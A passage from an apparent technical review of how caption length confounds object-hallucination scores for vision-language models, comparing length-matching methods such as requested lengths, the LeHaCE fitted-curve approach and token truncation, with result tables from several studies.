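According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), no single measure has become standard, and researchers usually report CHAIR and POPE together.

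### Requested lengths in MMGenBench

A simpler way to align lengths is to keep the captions and ask every model for the same number of words. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *MMGenBench*, asking four models for descriptions of under 20 words, 20 to 60 words, and over 60 words.

Their score, SIM, measures how well an image can be regenerated from its description, not how much the description hallucinates. An image generator creates a new image from the description, a second model converts the original and new images into lists of numbers, and SIM is the cosine similarity between the two lists. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

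| Model | Under 20 requested: actual words | SIM | 20–60 requested: actual words | SIM | Over 60 requested: actual words | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis1.6-9B | 22.5 | 0.526 | 55.9 | 0.583 | 90.4 | 0.593 |
| InternVL2-8B | 19.2 | 0.497 | 38.9 | 0.548 | 81.8 | 0.570 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 15.5 | 0.491 | 27.7 | 0.532 | 68.4 | 0.560 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 11.1 | 0.449 | 17.4 | 0.489 | 36.8 | 0.525 |

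Every model's score rose with the requested length, and the order of the four models stayed the same. The ranking may still depend on length, because the models' order by actual caption length was also the same in all three conditions and matched their order by score. Ovis always wrote the most and LLaVA-OneVision the least. When asked for more than 60 words, LLaVA-OneVision averaged fewer than 37.

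The gap between InternVL2 and LLaVA-OneVision shrinks when their captions are similar in actual length. With the 20-to-60-word instruction, InternVL2 is ahead by 0.059. When InternVL2's captions from the shortest condition (19.2 words on average) are compared with LLaVA-OneVision's from the middle one (17.4 words), the gap is only 0.008. At 38.9 and 36.8 words, it is 0.023. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from length. This is only a rough check, since it compares responses to different instructions and matches only average lengths. Individual captions varied widely in length. In InternVL2's longest condition, the mean was 82 words and the standard deviation was 83.

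The problem is larger across the 68 models that Huang and colleagues tested with the 20-to-60-word instruction. Average lengths ranged from 15.5 words for XinYuan-VL-2B to 382 for Cambrian-8B.

Even with perfect compliance, SIM would not measure how hallucination changes with length. A longer description can add several correct details and one false object and still produce a picture closer to the original, even though it would do worse on CHAIR_S. SIM does respond to false statements to some extent. When Huang and colleagues changed one fact in a description, the correct version scored higher in 71% of 300 cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. They also note that the length test can't separate the effect of wordiness from that of added detail.

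### Compliance with a requested length

More recent models also miss requested lengths. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions*, Nishida and Ishiguro (2026) asked Qwen3-VL models for one-sentence descriptions of either 10 to 14 or 20 to 24 words. With a two-word tolerance, the 4B model (4 billion parameters) met the requested length 87% of the time, the 8B model 77% and the 32B model 53%. The prompts also specified vocabulary and sentence structure, which may have made the length harder to meet.

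In *IF-VidCap* (2025), compliance with length limits in video captions improved with model size and reasoning ability, though such limits remained a major difficulty. Text-only models also have trouble with length. In *LIFEBench* (2025), many could follow moderate limits, but most struggled with very short or very long ones.

Training can largely solve the problem of models missing the requested length. After Nishida and Ishiguro fine-tuned the three Qwen3-VL models on suitable descriptions, all of them met the length requirement about 97% of the time. In *CaptionSmiths*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to take the desired length as a numerical input. On MSCOCO, its captions missed the target by 1.6 tokens, compared with 9.7 to 13.8 for versions that sorted lengths into groups. But retraining models before comparing them could change how often they hallucinate. Controlling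 length also doesn't prevent hallucination, which Saito and colleagues list as a limitation of their model in long captions.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 that control length through the prompt tend to score something other than hallucination. Nishida and Ishiguro mainly measure compliance. They also had people rate how faithful the descriptions were, but they used the ratings to compare trained with untrained models, not short captions with long ones. *CaptionQA* (2025) used four prompts that produced captions averaging 22, 356, 510 and 650 words, and scored how useful the captions were. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) used CaptionQA to compare models under strict length limits, and found that its 7B model matched a 32B one. A model could do well on such a test by fitting in more correct information, even if it also invented more objects.

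A hallucination test that requests captions of a set length would need to report their actual lengths, and preferably use several targets. A 20-word target mostly tests the obvious objects that models name first, so a model that does well at that length may still hallucinate in a long description. LeHaCE, a later method, used 25 instructions to get captions of many lengths and fitted a curve to the results, instead of relying on models to hit a target.

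## Fitting a curve of hallucination against length: LeHaCE

Models often miss a requested length, but varied prompts produce captions of many lengths. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, used this variation to estimate how much a model would hallucinate at any chosen length. Their method, LeHaCE (length-hallucination curve based hallucination evaluation), plots a model's CHAIR score against its average caption length, with one point per prompt, and fits a straight line through the points. The model's score at a given length is the height of the line there. The slope is a second score, which measures how quickly hallucination rises with caption length.

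Researchers had usually dealt with prompt sensitivity by averaging a model's scores over several prompts. Wei and colleagues object that averaging doesn't equalise length. Caption length can still differ greatly between prompt sets for the same model, and between models given the same set.

### Twelve models and 25 instructions

Wei and colleagues had 12 models describe 256 MSCOCO images with each of 25 instructions, from "Describe the image in one sentence" to requests for a comprehensive, in-depth description. They repeated this with 256 images from NoCaps, a dataset meant to test captions of objects that MSCOCO doesn't cover. Each model wrote 6,400 captions per dataset. Caption lengths are in words.

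The instructions were a poor guide to how much a model would write. InstructBLIP averaged 85 words when told to describe the image "in short" and 12 when asked for "a thorough account". When asked "Can you provide a description of the image?", InstructBLIP averaged 11 words and mPLUG-Owl averaged 97. The paper's text attributes these last two averages to MiniGPT-4 and Gemini-Pro-Vision, but its figure and full results contradict this. Those two models averaged 67 and 51 words.

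With that question, InstructBLIP had a CHAIR_S of 1.6% and mPLUG-Owl had 61.3%. On the fitted lines at 60 words, their scores are 26.9% and 36.3%. InstructBLIP still hallucinates less, but most of the original gap came from length.

Hallucination rose with caption length for all 12 models. The correlation between average length and CHAIR_I ranged from 0.75 for Gemini-Pro-Vision to 0.99 for mPLUG-Owl2, and for CHAIR_S it ranged from 0.91 to nearly 1. Li and colleagues had already seen scores worsen when a prompt led to longer captions, but they used only two prompts per model, too few to show the shape of the relationship.

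Every point for a model covers the same 256 images, unlike the length groups in *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest*, so differences between photographs can't produce the trend.

### The line and its slope

Let ℓᵢ be the average caption length under instruction i, and hᵢ the CHAIR score. The line is

LeHaCE(ℓ) = α + βℓ

Least squares chooses α and β to minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line, Σ(hᵢ − α − βℓᵢ)². Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

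α = h̄ − βℓ̄

where h̄ and ℓ̄ are the averages over all instructions. Doing the same for β, and substituting this value of α, gives

β = Σ(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)(hᵢ − h̄) ÷ Σ(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)²

Putting α back into the first equation shows how LeHaCE differs from averaging:

LeHaCE(ℓ) = h̄ + β(ℓ − ℓ̄)

The score is the ordinary average plus a correction for the difference between the chosen length and the model's average length. Averaging alone is equivalent to fitting a horizontal line (β = 0).

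The correction can change which of two models looks better. InternLM-XComposer has an average CHAIR_S of 18.0% on MSCOCO, slightly better than MiniGPT-4's 19.3%. But its captions average 37.6 words across the 25 instructions, against 51.1 for MiniGPT-4. At 60 words:

- InternLM-XComposer: 18.0 + 0.485 × (60 − 37.6) = 28.9%
- MiniGPT-4: 19.3 + 0.322 × (60 − 51.1) = 22.2%

MiniGPT-4 also has the lower score at 20, 40 and 80 words, the other lengths that Wei and colleagues report. InternLM-XComposer has the better plain average because its captions are shorter.

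A slope of 0.485 means that ten more words add 4.85 percentage points to CHAIR_S. This slope reflects both the extra chances to err in a longer caption and the higher error rate per mention. The CHAIR_I slope mainly reflects the higher error rate. On MSCOCO, it ranges from about 0.05 for Gemini-Pro-Vision to nearly 0.2 for Otter, so ten more words add roughly 0.5 to 2 percentage points to CHAIR_I.

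A model can have a low slope and still hallucinate often. LLaVA has the second-lowest CHAIR_S slope of the 12 models but the second-highest hallucination rate at 20 words. A model that hallucinated in nearly every caption, short or long, would have a slope close to zero.

### Rankings at different lengths

These are the CHAIR_S scores on the fitted lines for MSCOCO, in order of the score at 80 words:

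| Model | 20 words | 40 words | 60 words | 80 words | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 8.00 | 12.61 | 17.22 | 21.83 | 0.23 |
| VPGTrans | 9.08 | 15.01 | 20.94 | 26.86 | 0.30 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.27 | 15.71 | 22.15 | 28.59 | 0.32 |
| LLaVA | 14.48 | 20.31 | 26.14 | 31.97 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-VL | 6.15 | 15.31 | 24.47 | 33.63 | 0.46 |
| Lynx | 8.00 | 17.48 | 26.97 | 36.46 | 0.47 |
| InstructBLIP | 5.61 | 16.24 | 26.87 | 37.50 | 0.53 |
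| InternLM-XComposer | 9.48 | 19.18 | 28.88 | 38.58 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 11.31 | 22.99 | 34.66 | 46.34 | 0.58 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 8.19 | 21.66 | 35.12 | 48.59 | 0.67 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 11.18 | 23.71 | 36.25 | 48.79 | 0.63 |
| Otter | 15.31 | 29.88 | 44.45 | 59.02 | 0.73 |

Even when captions are compared at equal length, the ranking of models depends on which length the researcher picks. InstructBLIP is first at 20 words and seventh at 80, while LLaVA goes from eleventh to fourth, and their lines cross at about 57 words. Of the 66 pairs of models, 22 change order between 20 and 80 words. Some rankings are more stable. Otter is last at every length, and Gemini-Pro-Vision is first from 40 words upwards.

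The scores for individual instructions also show InstructBLIP and LLaVA switching order, but at longer caption lengths than the fitted lines suggest. On the four instructions that drew 76 to 85 words from InstructBLIP, its CHAIR_S averages 31.9%, well below the 37.5% on its fitted line and almost the same as LLaVA's fitted score at 80 words. The reversal is clear only in longer captions. On the five instructions that drew 94 to 101 words from InstructBLIP, its CHAIR_S averages 52.3%, while LLaVA scored about 37% on the two instructions that drew captions in that range from it.

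InstructBLIP's fitted line is off by more than five points at 80 words, even though length accounts for 96% of the variation in its scores. Ten of its 25 data points are at 11 or 12 words and another ten are above 75, with only five in between. Data in two distant groups will usually show a high linear correlation, whatever the shape of the relationship between or within the groups.

Rankings also depend on the image dataset. Gemini-Pro-Vision ranks first at 80 words on MSCOCO but eighth on NoCaps, where its slope is 0.60 instead of 0.23. Qwen-VL ranks first on NoCaps at 40, 60 and 80 words. Hallucination rates were higher on NoCaps overall, and the CHAIR_S slope was steeper for ten of the 12 models. Wei and colleagues attribute this to models usually having seen MSCOCO images in training. Differences in how the two datasets label objects could also contribute. Either way, a model's slope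 depends on the images used to measure it.

Reversals with length also occur in newer systems. *EVA-Cap* (2026) introduces a model for captioning videos with sound and reports that this model hallucinates less than a competing model in short and medium-length captions but more in the longest ones.

### Instructions with effects beyond length

Wei and colleagues conclude that instructions affect hallucination only indirectly, by changing how much a model writes. If so, two instructions that produce captions of the same length should give about the same score. They often do, which is why most of the lines fit well, but the full results contain some large exceptions.

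| Model | Instruction | Average words | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | "Describe this image." | 90.5 | 35.6 |
| InstructBLIP | "Provide a detailed description of this image." | 94.1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | "Can you describe the scene in the image in great detail?" | 84.7 | 31.3 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | "Provide a detailed description of this image." | 88.6 | 59.0 |

In both pairs, the captions differ in length by about four words. The fitted slopes predict a difference of roughly two points for that change in length, but the actual differences are 16 and 28 points. With 256 images per instruction, random variation between captions is unlikely to explain gaps this large, and LLaMA-Adapter-v2 has a gap of nearly 20 points between the same two instructions on NoCaps.

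There is no simple rule for which instructions do this. The request to describe the scene "in great detail" gave LLaMA-Adapter-v2 an unusually low score for the length of its captions, but gave MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP unusually high ones.

The instruction "What objects or subjects are present in the image?" fairly consistently raised CHAIR_S above a model's fitted line, doing so for ten of the 12 models on MSCOCO and nine on NoCaps. Otter's score was 32.8% at 23.5 words, compared with 17.9% on its line. A question about objects probably leads a model to name more of them per word, which raises CHAIR_S. But CHAIR_I was also above the line for ten models on MSCOCO, so the extra mentions were probably also less reliable.

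These instructions clearly affect the scores mainly through length, but not entirely. The correlation also can't separate length from what usually comes with it. An instruction that asks for detail makes captions longer and also directs the model towards small or doubtful objects in the background, and the fitted line attributes the combined effect to length.

### Banning words that introduce more objects

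Wei and colleagues also found that hallucinations were more common in captions with words and phrases that extend a list or add information, like "in addition", "including", "such as" and "also". These phrases became more frequent as captions got longer. The researchers then prevented ten of the models from using them and fitted new lines.

On MSCOCO, the average CHAIR_S at 60 words fell from 29.1% to 26.6%, and the average slope from 0.48 to 0.44. CLIPScore, a measure of how well a caption matches its image, stayed at 0.81. Because the comparison is at a fixed length, shorter captions alone can't explain the improvement, although the ban may also have led models to name fewer objects per word.

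LLaVA's results show why the fixed length is useful. Its plain average over the 25 instructions fell by nearly five points, from 22.8% to 18.0%, but its score at 80 words fell by only 1.3 points, from 32.0% to 30.7%. The fitted lines imply that its captions shrank from about 49 words to 42, which accounts for part of the larger drop. On NoCaps the plain average also improved, from 38.3% to 34.0%, but the score at 80 words got slightly worse, rising from 53.4% to 54.7%. From the averages alone, a reader would conclude that the ban had helped LLaVA with long captions on both datasets.

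### Stability across sets of instructions

If LeHaCE removes the effect of length, a model should get similar scores from different sets of instructions. To test this, Wei and colleagues drew three non-overlapping sets from the 25 instructions and scored each model on each set. They measured the spread with the relative standard deviation, the standard deviation of the three scores divided by their mean. They repeated the draw ten times for each set size, from three to eight instructions, and averaged the results.

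They also tried quadratic and cubic curves in place of the line. These are some of the relative standard deviations for CHAIR_S on MSCOCO, where lower is more stable:

| Model | Instructions per set | Plain average | Line | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 8 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 33.42 |
| InstructBLIP | 8 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
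| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 1.76 |

With eight instructions, the fitted line is much more stable than the plain average. For mPLUG-Owl2, the typical spread falls from 31% of the mean with averaging to 4% with the line. With five or more instructions, the line is at least as stable as averaging for every model on MSCOCO, for both CHAIR scores.

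With only three instructions, the fitted line can give less stable scores than the average. LLaMA-Adapter-v2 is the most extreme case on MSCOCO, and five of the 12 models had less stable CHAIR_I scores with the line. If all three instructions happen to produce captions of about 60 words, small random differences between them determine the slope, and the estimate for 20 words can be far off.

The comparison with quadratic and cubic curves suggests that a line may be the best choice for a handful of instructions. It doesn't show that hallucination grows linearly with length, though Wei and colleagues take it as support for that assumption. A curve with more coefficients needs more data to estimate reliably, so it will vary more between small sets of instructions even if it is closer to the true shape. For example, InstructBLIP's scores appear to bend upwards in long captions, yet its quadratic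 fit is less stable than its linear one.

The test also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of images. All the sets use the same 256 images, and a different sample would give different scores. For one instruction and a CHAIR_S between 30% and 50%, the standard error from this choice is about 3 points. Combining 25 instructions doesn't remove this error, because they share the images. Some of it cancels when two models describe the same images. But at 80 words, only about one point separates each of Lynx, InstructBLIP and InternLM-XComposer from the next, so their order means little.

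### Outside the observed lengths

A fitted line gives a score at any length, including lengths outside the range of the data. Lynx averaged at least 35 words on MSCOCO under every instruction, even those that asked for one sentence. Its score of 8.0% at 20 words, which ties it for third place, is therefore an extrapolation. InternLM-XComposer's score at 80 words is also an extrapolation, because its longest average was 72 words.

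The line can also produce impossible values. InstructBLIP's CHAIR_S line is

CHAIR_S = 0.531 × length − 5.0

which is below zero for captions shorter than about nine words. This has little practical importance, because the model's shortest captions averaged nearly 11 words. The problem at the other end is more serious. The line for mPLUG-Owl2 passes 100% at 156 words and the one for Otter at 136, so the true relationship has to flatten somewhere. Wang and Li's chest radiograph study, which grouped individual outputs by length, shows what that can look like. Wang and Li found hallucinations in 74.7% of outputs in the middle fifth by length, 92.9% in the next and 97.3% in the longest.

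Gemini-Pro-Vision may already show some flattening. Its longest captions, averaging 135 words, had a CHAIR_S of 25.4%, about nine points below its fitted line. But those captions all came from one instruction, which asked for an "analysis" of the image, and some of the extra text may not have mentioned objects.

Another limit is that LeHaCE fits averages of 256 captions, which smooth out most of the variation between captions. A correlation of 0.98 across instructions therefore doesn't mean that length predicts errors nearly perfectly in individual captions, and the correlation was much weaker across the individual outputs in Wang and Li's study. LeHaCE can estimate how a model's score would change if its captions were longer on average, but not which of its captions are likely to be wrong.

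### Use with current models

All 12 models date from 2023, and only Gemini-Pro-Vision was proprietary. No later study appears to have applied LeHaCE to newer models. The method would suit them, since Wei and colleagues note that it can use any hallucination score in place of CHAIR, but the range of 20 to 80 words would not. Xie and colleagues' results give an average length of 326 for Qwen3.5-9B. If that figure is in words, the line fitted to mPLUG-Owl2 would give a CHAIR_S of 214% at that length. A test of current models would need instructions that produce much longer captions, and probably a curve that levels off below 100%, such as a logistic one.

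The closest recent work to LeHaCE is by Han and colleagues, who compared how fast hallucination grows with length before and after training, but did not fit a line. They divided response lengths by a common factor for each pair of original and trained models, so the curves show whether training helped a given model but not how two different models compare.

The 2023 slopes still provide a rough check on newer results. Xie and colleagues applied their mitigation method to GLM-4.1V-9B and lowered its CHAIR_S from 26.2 to 17.6, while the average caption length fell from 145.7 to 136.5. If shorter captions explained the whole drop, each unit of length would have to add about 0.93 points to CHAIR_S. The steepest of the 12 MSCOCO slopes is 0.73 per word, and slopes should be flatter in long captions, so the method very probably did more than shorten the text.

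Such a check would also help with studies of prompts. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports that changing the prompt can reduce hallucination. Lines fitted to several prompts would show how much of such a reduction remains at equal length.

LeHaCE's main practical drawback is that it needs at least four or five captions per image, generated under instructions that produce a good spread of lengths, while a standard CHAIR test needs only one. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it can't work with a single instruction, but consider this a minor limitation because researchers often use several anyway. Truncation would need only one set of captions, but they decided against it because complete descriptions are closer to what people get when they use these models.

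## Cutting captions to the same number of tokens: the CAS study

The most common way to match caption lengths is to limit every caption to the same number of tokens. Researchers can set the limit before the model generates a caption or truncate the finished caption. Wu, Zhang and Song (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, used truncation to check CAS, a hallucination mitigation method. Most of its benefit remained after truncation for three models, but very little remained for the fourth.

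With greedy decoding, stopping generation at a token budget produces the same text as cutting the finished caption to that length, because the budget does not affect which token the model chooses next. If the model ends its caption after 40 tokens, a higher limit of either kind changes nothing.

Under other ways of generating text, a caption generated with a short token limit can differ from the start of a longer one. Beam search keeps several partial captions at each step and returns the one with the best overall score. The highest-scoring caption at token 64 may be overtaken later, so the long caption may begin differently from the short one. Random sampling gives different text on each run unless the random numbers are the same. Diffusion models start with a fixed number of blanks and take all of them as input, so changing that number can change the caption from its first word.

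### Reporting at 64 and 512 tokens

The habit of reporting CHAIR at two budgets goes back to Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *OPERA*. OPERA is a mitigation method for beam search that penalises candidate captions when the model's attention settles too heavily on a few earlier tokens. The researchers cited the POPE study for the effect of length on CHAIR and, to make the evaluation fair, used budgets of 64 and 512 tokens. These are their results for the unmodified models with greedy decoding:

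| Model | CHAIR_S, 512 tokens | CHAIR_S, 64 tokens | CHAIR_I, 512 tokens | CHAIR_I, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 24.2 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 | 20.6 | 14.7 | 6.2 |
| Shikra | 55.8 | 22.0 | 15.4 | 7.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 | 30.0 | 23.7 | 14.5 |

On both measures, MiniGPT-4 ranks first at 512 tokens but third at 64. The lines that Wei and colleagues fitted show a similar pattern, with MiniGPT-4 third of 12 models at 80 words and seventh at 20.

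The choice of token budget can also reverse a comparison between decoding methods. On LLaVA-1.5, greedy decoding has a lower CHAIR_S than beam search at 512 tokens (45.0 against 48.8) but a higher one at 64 (20.6 against 18.8). Gaps of this size could be chance with 500 images, but *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the same reversal, with 46.2 against 49.4 at 512 tokens and 21.0 against 18.2 at 64.

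Xing and colleagues used the same two token limits as OPERA to offset the effects of response length and prompt wording, and to examine short and long responses separately.

Later studies also evaluate captions at fixed token limits, but not always the same limits as the CAS study. *Beyond Single Models* (2025) reports 64-token results in the main text and 512-token results in an appendix. *One Token, Two Fates* (2026) uses limits of 64 and 128 tokens. *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses only 512, to catch hallucinations that emerge in longer text.

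In *VIGOR*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) applied the two lengths to diffusion models. These models usually first fill in the blanks they are most confident about, even when that confidence comes from common word patterns rather than the image. VIGOR instead starts with the blanks whose predictions depend most on the image.

| Model | Length setting | CHAIR_S without and with VIGOR | CHAIR_I without and with VIGOR |
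|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V | 64 | 32.7, 24.8 | 22.1, 18.8 |
| LLaDA-V | 512 | 47.5, 42.4 | 31.0, 26.2 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | 64 | 33.3, 26.1 | 24.5, 14.4 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | 512 | 49.1, 43.3 | 30.7, 26.0 |

CHAIR_S improves more at 64 tokens than at 512 for both models, falling by 24% compared with 11% for LLaDA-V, and by 22% compared with 12% for Lumina-DiMOO. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first blanks filled have more influence on a short caption.

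The CHAIR_I results are less consistent. For LLaDA-V, CHAIR_I drops by more points at 512 tokens than at 64 (4.8 against 3.3), but the relative reduction is about 15% at both. The larger fall in LLaDA-V's CHAIR_S at 64 may therefore come from captions that name fewer objects, or from errors that cluster in fewer captions. The 64-token captions aren't the openings of the 512-token ones, so the table can't show whether VIGOR works better early or late in a given caption.

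### CAS before and after truncation

CAS (context-preference activation steering) finds two directions in a model's internal activations. One is related to how much the model relies on the image over general knowledge, and the other to how much it relies on the image over text. While the model writes, CAS adds multiples of these directions to the output of four layers, with signs and strengths chosen separately for each model.

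Wu and colleagues had four models describe 500 MSCOCO images, using greedy decoding and a 512-token budget. They then cut the captions to their first 64 tokens and scored them again. The table gives CHAIR_S, with the relative reductions worked out from their scores:

| Model | Full caption: unmodified | With CAS | Reduction | First 64 tokens: unmodified | With CAS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
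| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6 | 35.8 | 38% | 43.4 | 30.8 | 29% |
| Shikra | 61.0 | 44.0 | 28% | 41.8 | 32.0 | 23% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.6 | 36.0 | 32% | 38.6 | 28.2 | 27% |
| Qwen-VL | 50.8 | 38.0 | 25% | 30.4 | 28.4 | 7% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that CAS also reduces hallucination in shorter, length-aligned captions. The first three rows support this. CAS also reduced CHAIR_I in the truncated captions, by 21% for LLaVA-1.5, 26% for Shikra and 22% for InstructBLIP. F1 in these captions rose for LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra and stayed level for InstructBLIP, so CAS didn't reduce hallucination simply by leaving objects out.

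The reduction in CHAIR_S is smaller after truncation for all four models, whereas a uniform improvement should produce a larger one. Suppose a method lowers the error rate from 10% to 6.7% at every position. By the formula for independent mentions, CHAIR_S falls by 31% in captions with three mentions (from 27% to 19%) and by 23% in captions with ten (from 65% to 50%). CAS must therefore either reduce errors more in the later text or make the captions shorter.

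CAS's design gives some reason to expect a larger effect late in the caption. For some models, its strength varies with position and is greatest where hallucinations were most common in a separate set of captions. This can't fully explain why the reduction shrank, because it also shrank on Shikra, where CAS uses a constant strength.

The truncated comparison includes only CAS and the unmodified models. Wu and colleagues compared CAS with eight other mitigation methods at full length, and on LLaVA-1.5 the CHAIR_S of PAI (37.4) was close to that of CAS (35.8). It is unknown which of the two would do better at 64 tokens. Truncation would remove many of the repeated sentences that lower PAI's CHAIR_I.

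### The Qwen-VL result

For Qwen-VL, the reduction in CHAIR_S drops from 25% to 7% after truncation, and CHAIR_I gets slightly worse, going from 9.80 to 9.95. Part of this could be chance. The truncated CHAIR_S scores correspond to 152 of 500 captions containing a hallucinated object without CAS, and 142 of 500 with it. If the two sets of captions were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 3 percentage points, which is larger than the 2-point difference. The standard error is probably somewhat smaller because both sets describe the same images. The result is compatible with either no early benefit or a modest one.

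CAS lowered CHAIR_I for complete Qwen-VL captions from 15.00 to 12.19. If the early error rate really didn't change, this improvement must come from the text after token 64. If half of the object mentions in the complete captions come after that point, both with and without CAS, then about 20% of those later mentions are wrong without CAS and about 14% with it.

Shorter captions could produce the same scores. If late mentions were still wrong 20% of the time with CAS, their share of all mentions would have to fall from 50% to about 22%, and the captions would contain roughly a third fewer object mentions. F1 for the complete captions rose slightly, from 75.4 to 76.1, while CHAIR_I fell, which implies that recall barely changed. A real drop in late errors therefore seems more likely than a large cut in content, although CAS could have removed repeated mentions without lowering recall. Average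 caption lengths with and without CAS would help settle this, but Wu and colleagues don't report them.

The CAS study took one step to align caption lengths between models. Under the standard prompt, "Please describe this image in detail.", Qwen-VL wrote noticeably shorter captions than the other three models. The study removed the word "Please" for Qwen-VL and reports that this brought its average length into line.

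This makes the four models easier to compare with one another, but the main question is whether CAS improves each model, which only requires the same prompt with and without CAS. The rewording may also have made CAS look better on Qwen-VL. If CAS helps there mostly after token 64, a prompt that produces longer captions leaves more room for improvement. Wei and colleagues' results also show that two similar instructions can give substantially different scores at about the same caption length, so the rewording may have had effects besides changing the length.

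### Unusually high scores at 64 tokens

The truncated scores for the unmodified models are much higher than those in other studies. Wu and colleagues report a CHAIR_S of 43.4 for LLaVA-1.5 at 64 tokens, about twice the 20.6 in OPERA, the 21.0 that Xing and colleagues found, and the 20.4 in *Hallucination-aware intermediate representation edit in large vision-language models* (2026). Some of these studies limited the number of generated tokens and others cut finished captions, but with greedy decoding this difference shouldn't matter.

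Differences in the images or the scoring code could raise hallucination scores generally, but they would probably affect the full captions as well. The full-length scores are much closer than the scores for shortened captions, and for InstructBLIP the CAS study's score is lower than OPERA's (52.6 against 58.8). The results differ mainly in how much shortening the captions lowers the score. Going from 512 tokens to 64 lowers CHAIR_S by 54% for LLaVA-1.5, 61% for Shikra and 49% for InstructBLIP in OPERA's results, but by 25%, 31% and 27% in the CAS study.

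One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the cut in the CAS study fell later than token 64, for example if the code counted words. In *Tell Models Where to Deviate*, unmodified captions average 75.6 words or 97.0 tokens, about 1.28 tokens per word. At that rate, 64 tokens hold about 50 words, and a cut at 64 words would fall at about token 82. A later cut would still allow a fair comparison with and without CAS, but the scores wouldn't be comparable with other papers' results at 64 tokens.

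### Errors after the cut

Truncation discards the part of the caption where most of the errors are. The LLaVA-1.5 baseline in the results of Xing and colleagues allows a rough estimate:

| Token budget | Average length | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 97.2 | 46.2 | 12.9 | 80.3 |
| 64 | 54.9 | 21.0 | 6.2 | 66.3 |

The shorter captions keep 56% of the text. If object mentions are spread evenly, 56 of every 100 mentions in the full captions come before the cut, and about 3.5 of those are wrong (56 × 6.2%). The full captions have 12.9 wrong mentions per 100, so the other 9.4, or around 73% of the errors, come after the cut, where more than a fifth of mentions are wrong. The cut loses only about a sixth of the real objects that the full captions mention.

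A score computed on the first 64 tokens misses any reduction in later errors, even when a method achieves it by improving the opening. When Peng and colleagues chose a second sentence without hallucinated objects, the later sentences improved too. Much of that improvement could come after the 64th token.

A shorter token budget can make a method look better as well as worse, so a method's result at one budget is a poor guide to its result at another. *Hallucination-aware intermediate representation edit in large vision-language models* describes a method that uses a small trained classifier to determine when to edit a model's activations. On LLaVA-1.5, the method lowers CHAIR_S by 41% at 512 tokens and 25% at 64. On InstructBLIP, it lowers CHAIR_S by 24% at 512 tokens and 42% at 64.

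Scoring at several cut-offs would help, and with greedy decoding it requires no extra captions. A researcher can truncate one set of finished captions at 32, 64, 96 and 128 tokens and plot the scores. The curve would show where in the caption a method reduces errors, without the changes of wording that LeHaCE relies on.

The score for complete captions is still the best guide to what users get, but truncation can help explain why that score improved. If an improvement remains when both sets of captions are equally long, a difference in length can't account for it.

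### Unequal lengths under the same limit

A shared token limit makes captions equal in length only if nearly all of them reach it. Xing and colleagues report average caption lengths for seven combinations of model and decoding method. With a 64-token limit, the averages range from 52.7 to 54.9. With a 512-token limit, they range from 91.8 to 117.9, because most captions end long before the limit. The 512-token limit does almost nothing to align lengths for these models, although results under it often appear alongside the 64-token results as a fair comparison.

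LLaVA-RLHF, a version of LLaVA trained on human preferences, produced the longest captions at 512 tokens. They were 21% longer than the baseline's but had a slightly lower CHAIR_S (43.6 against 46.2) and a lower CHAIR_I (10.5 against 12.9). The extra length works against LLaVA-RLHF here, so the comparison probably understates its advantage.

A 512-token limit may cut off captions from newer models. If the average length of 326 that Xie and colleagues report for Qwen3.5-9B is in words, it corresponds to roughly 420 tokens at the rate above, and many captions would reach the limit. The usual "full-length" score would then be based partly on truncated captions. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so even captions that all reach 64 tokens can differ in word count.

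A more serious problem arises when a mitigation method makes captions end early. If, under the same budget, the unmodified model writes 64 tokens and the modified one stops after 40, the modified caption has an advantage. Cutting each pair of captions to the length of the shorter one would remove this advantage. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) instead uses shared budgets of 64, 80 and 128 tokens, and the modified model still writes shorter captions at each.

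## A mitigation method that halves caption length

In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) retrained a small part of LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested it on 400 MSCOCO images. CHAIR_S fell from 37.0% to 23.0% and CHAIR_I from 15.6% to 9.6%. But the average caption also shrank from 61.1 words to 29.6, and recall fell from 78% to 70%. The researchers acknowledge that the scores improved partly because the model hallucinated less and partly because it said less. Judging roughly from their figures, shorter captions seem to account for most of the drop in CHAIR_S.

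### Retraining 32 attention heads

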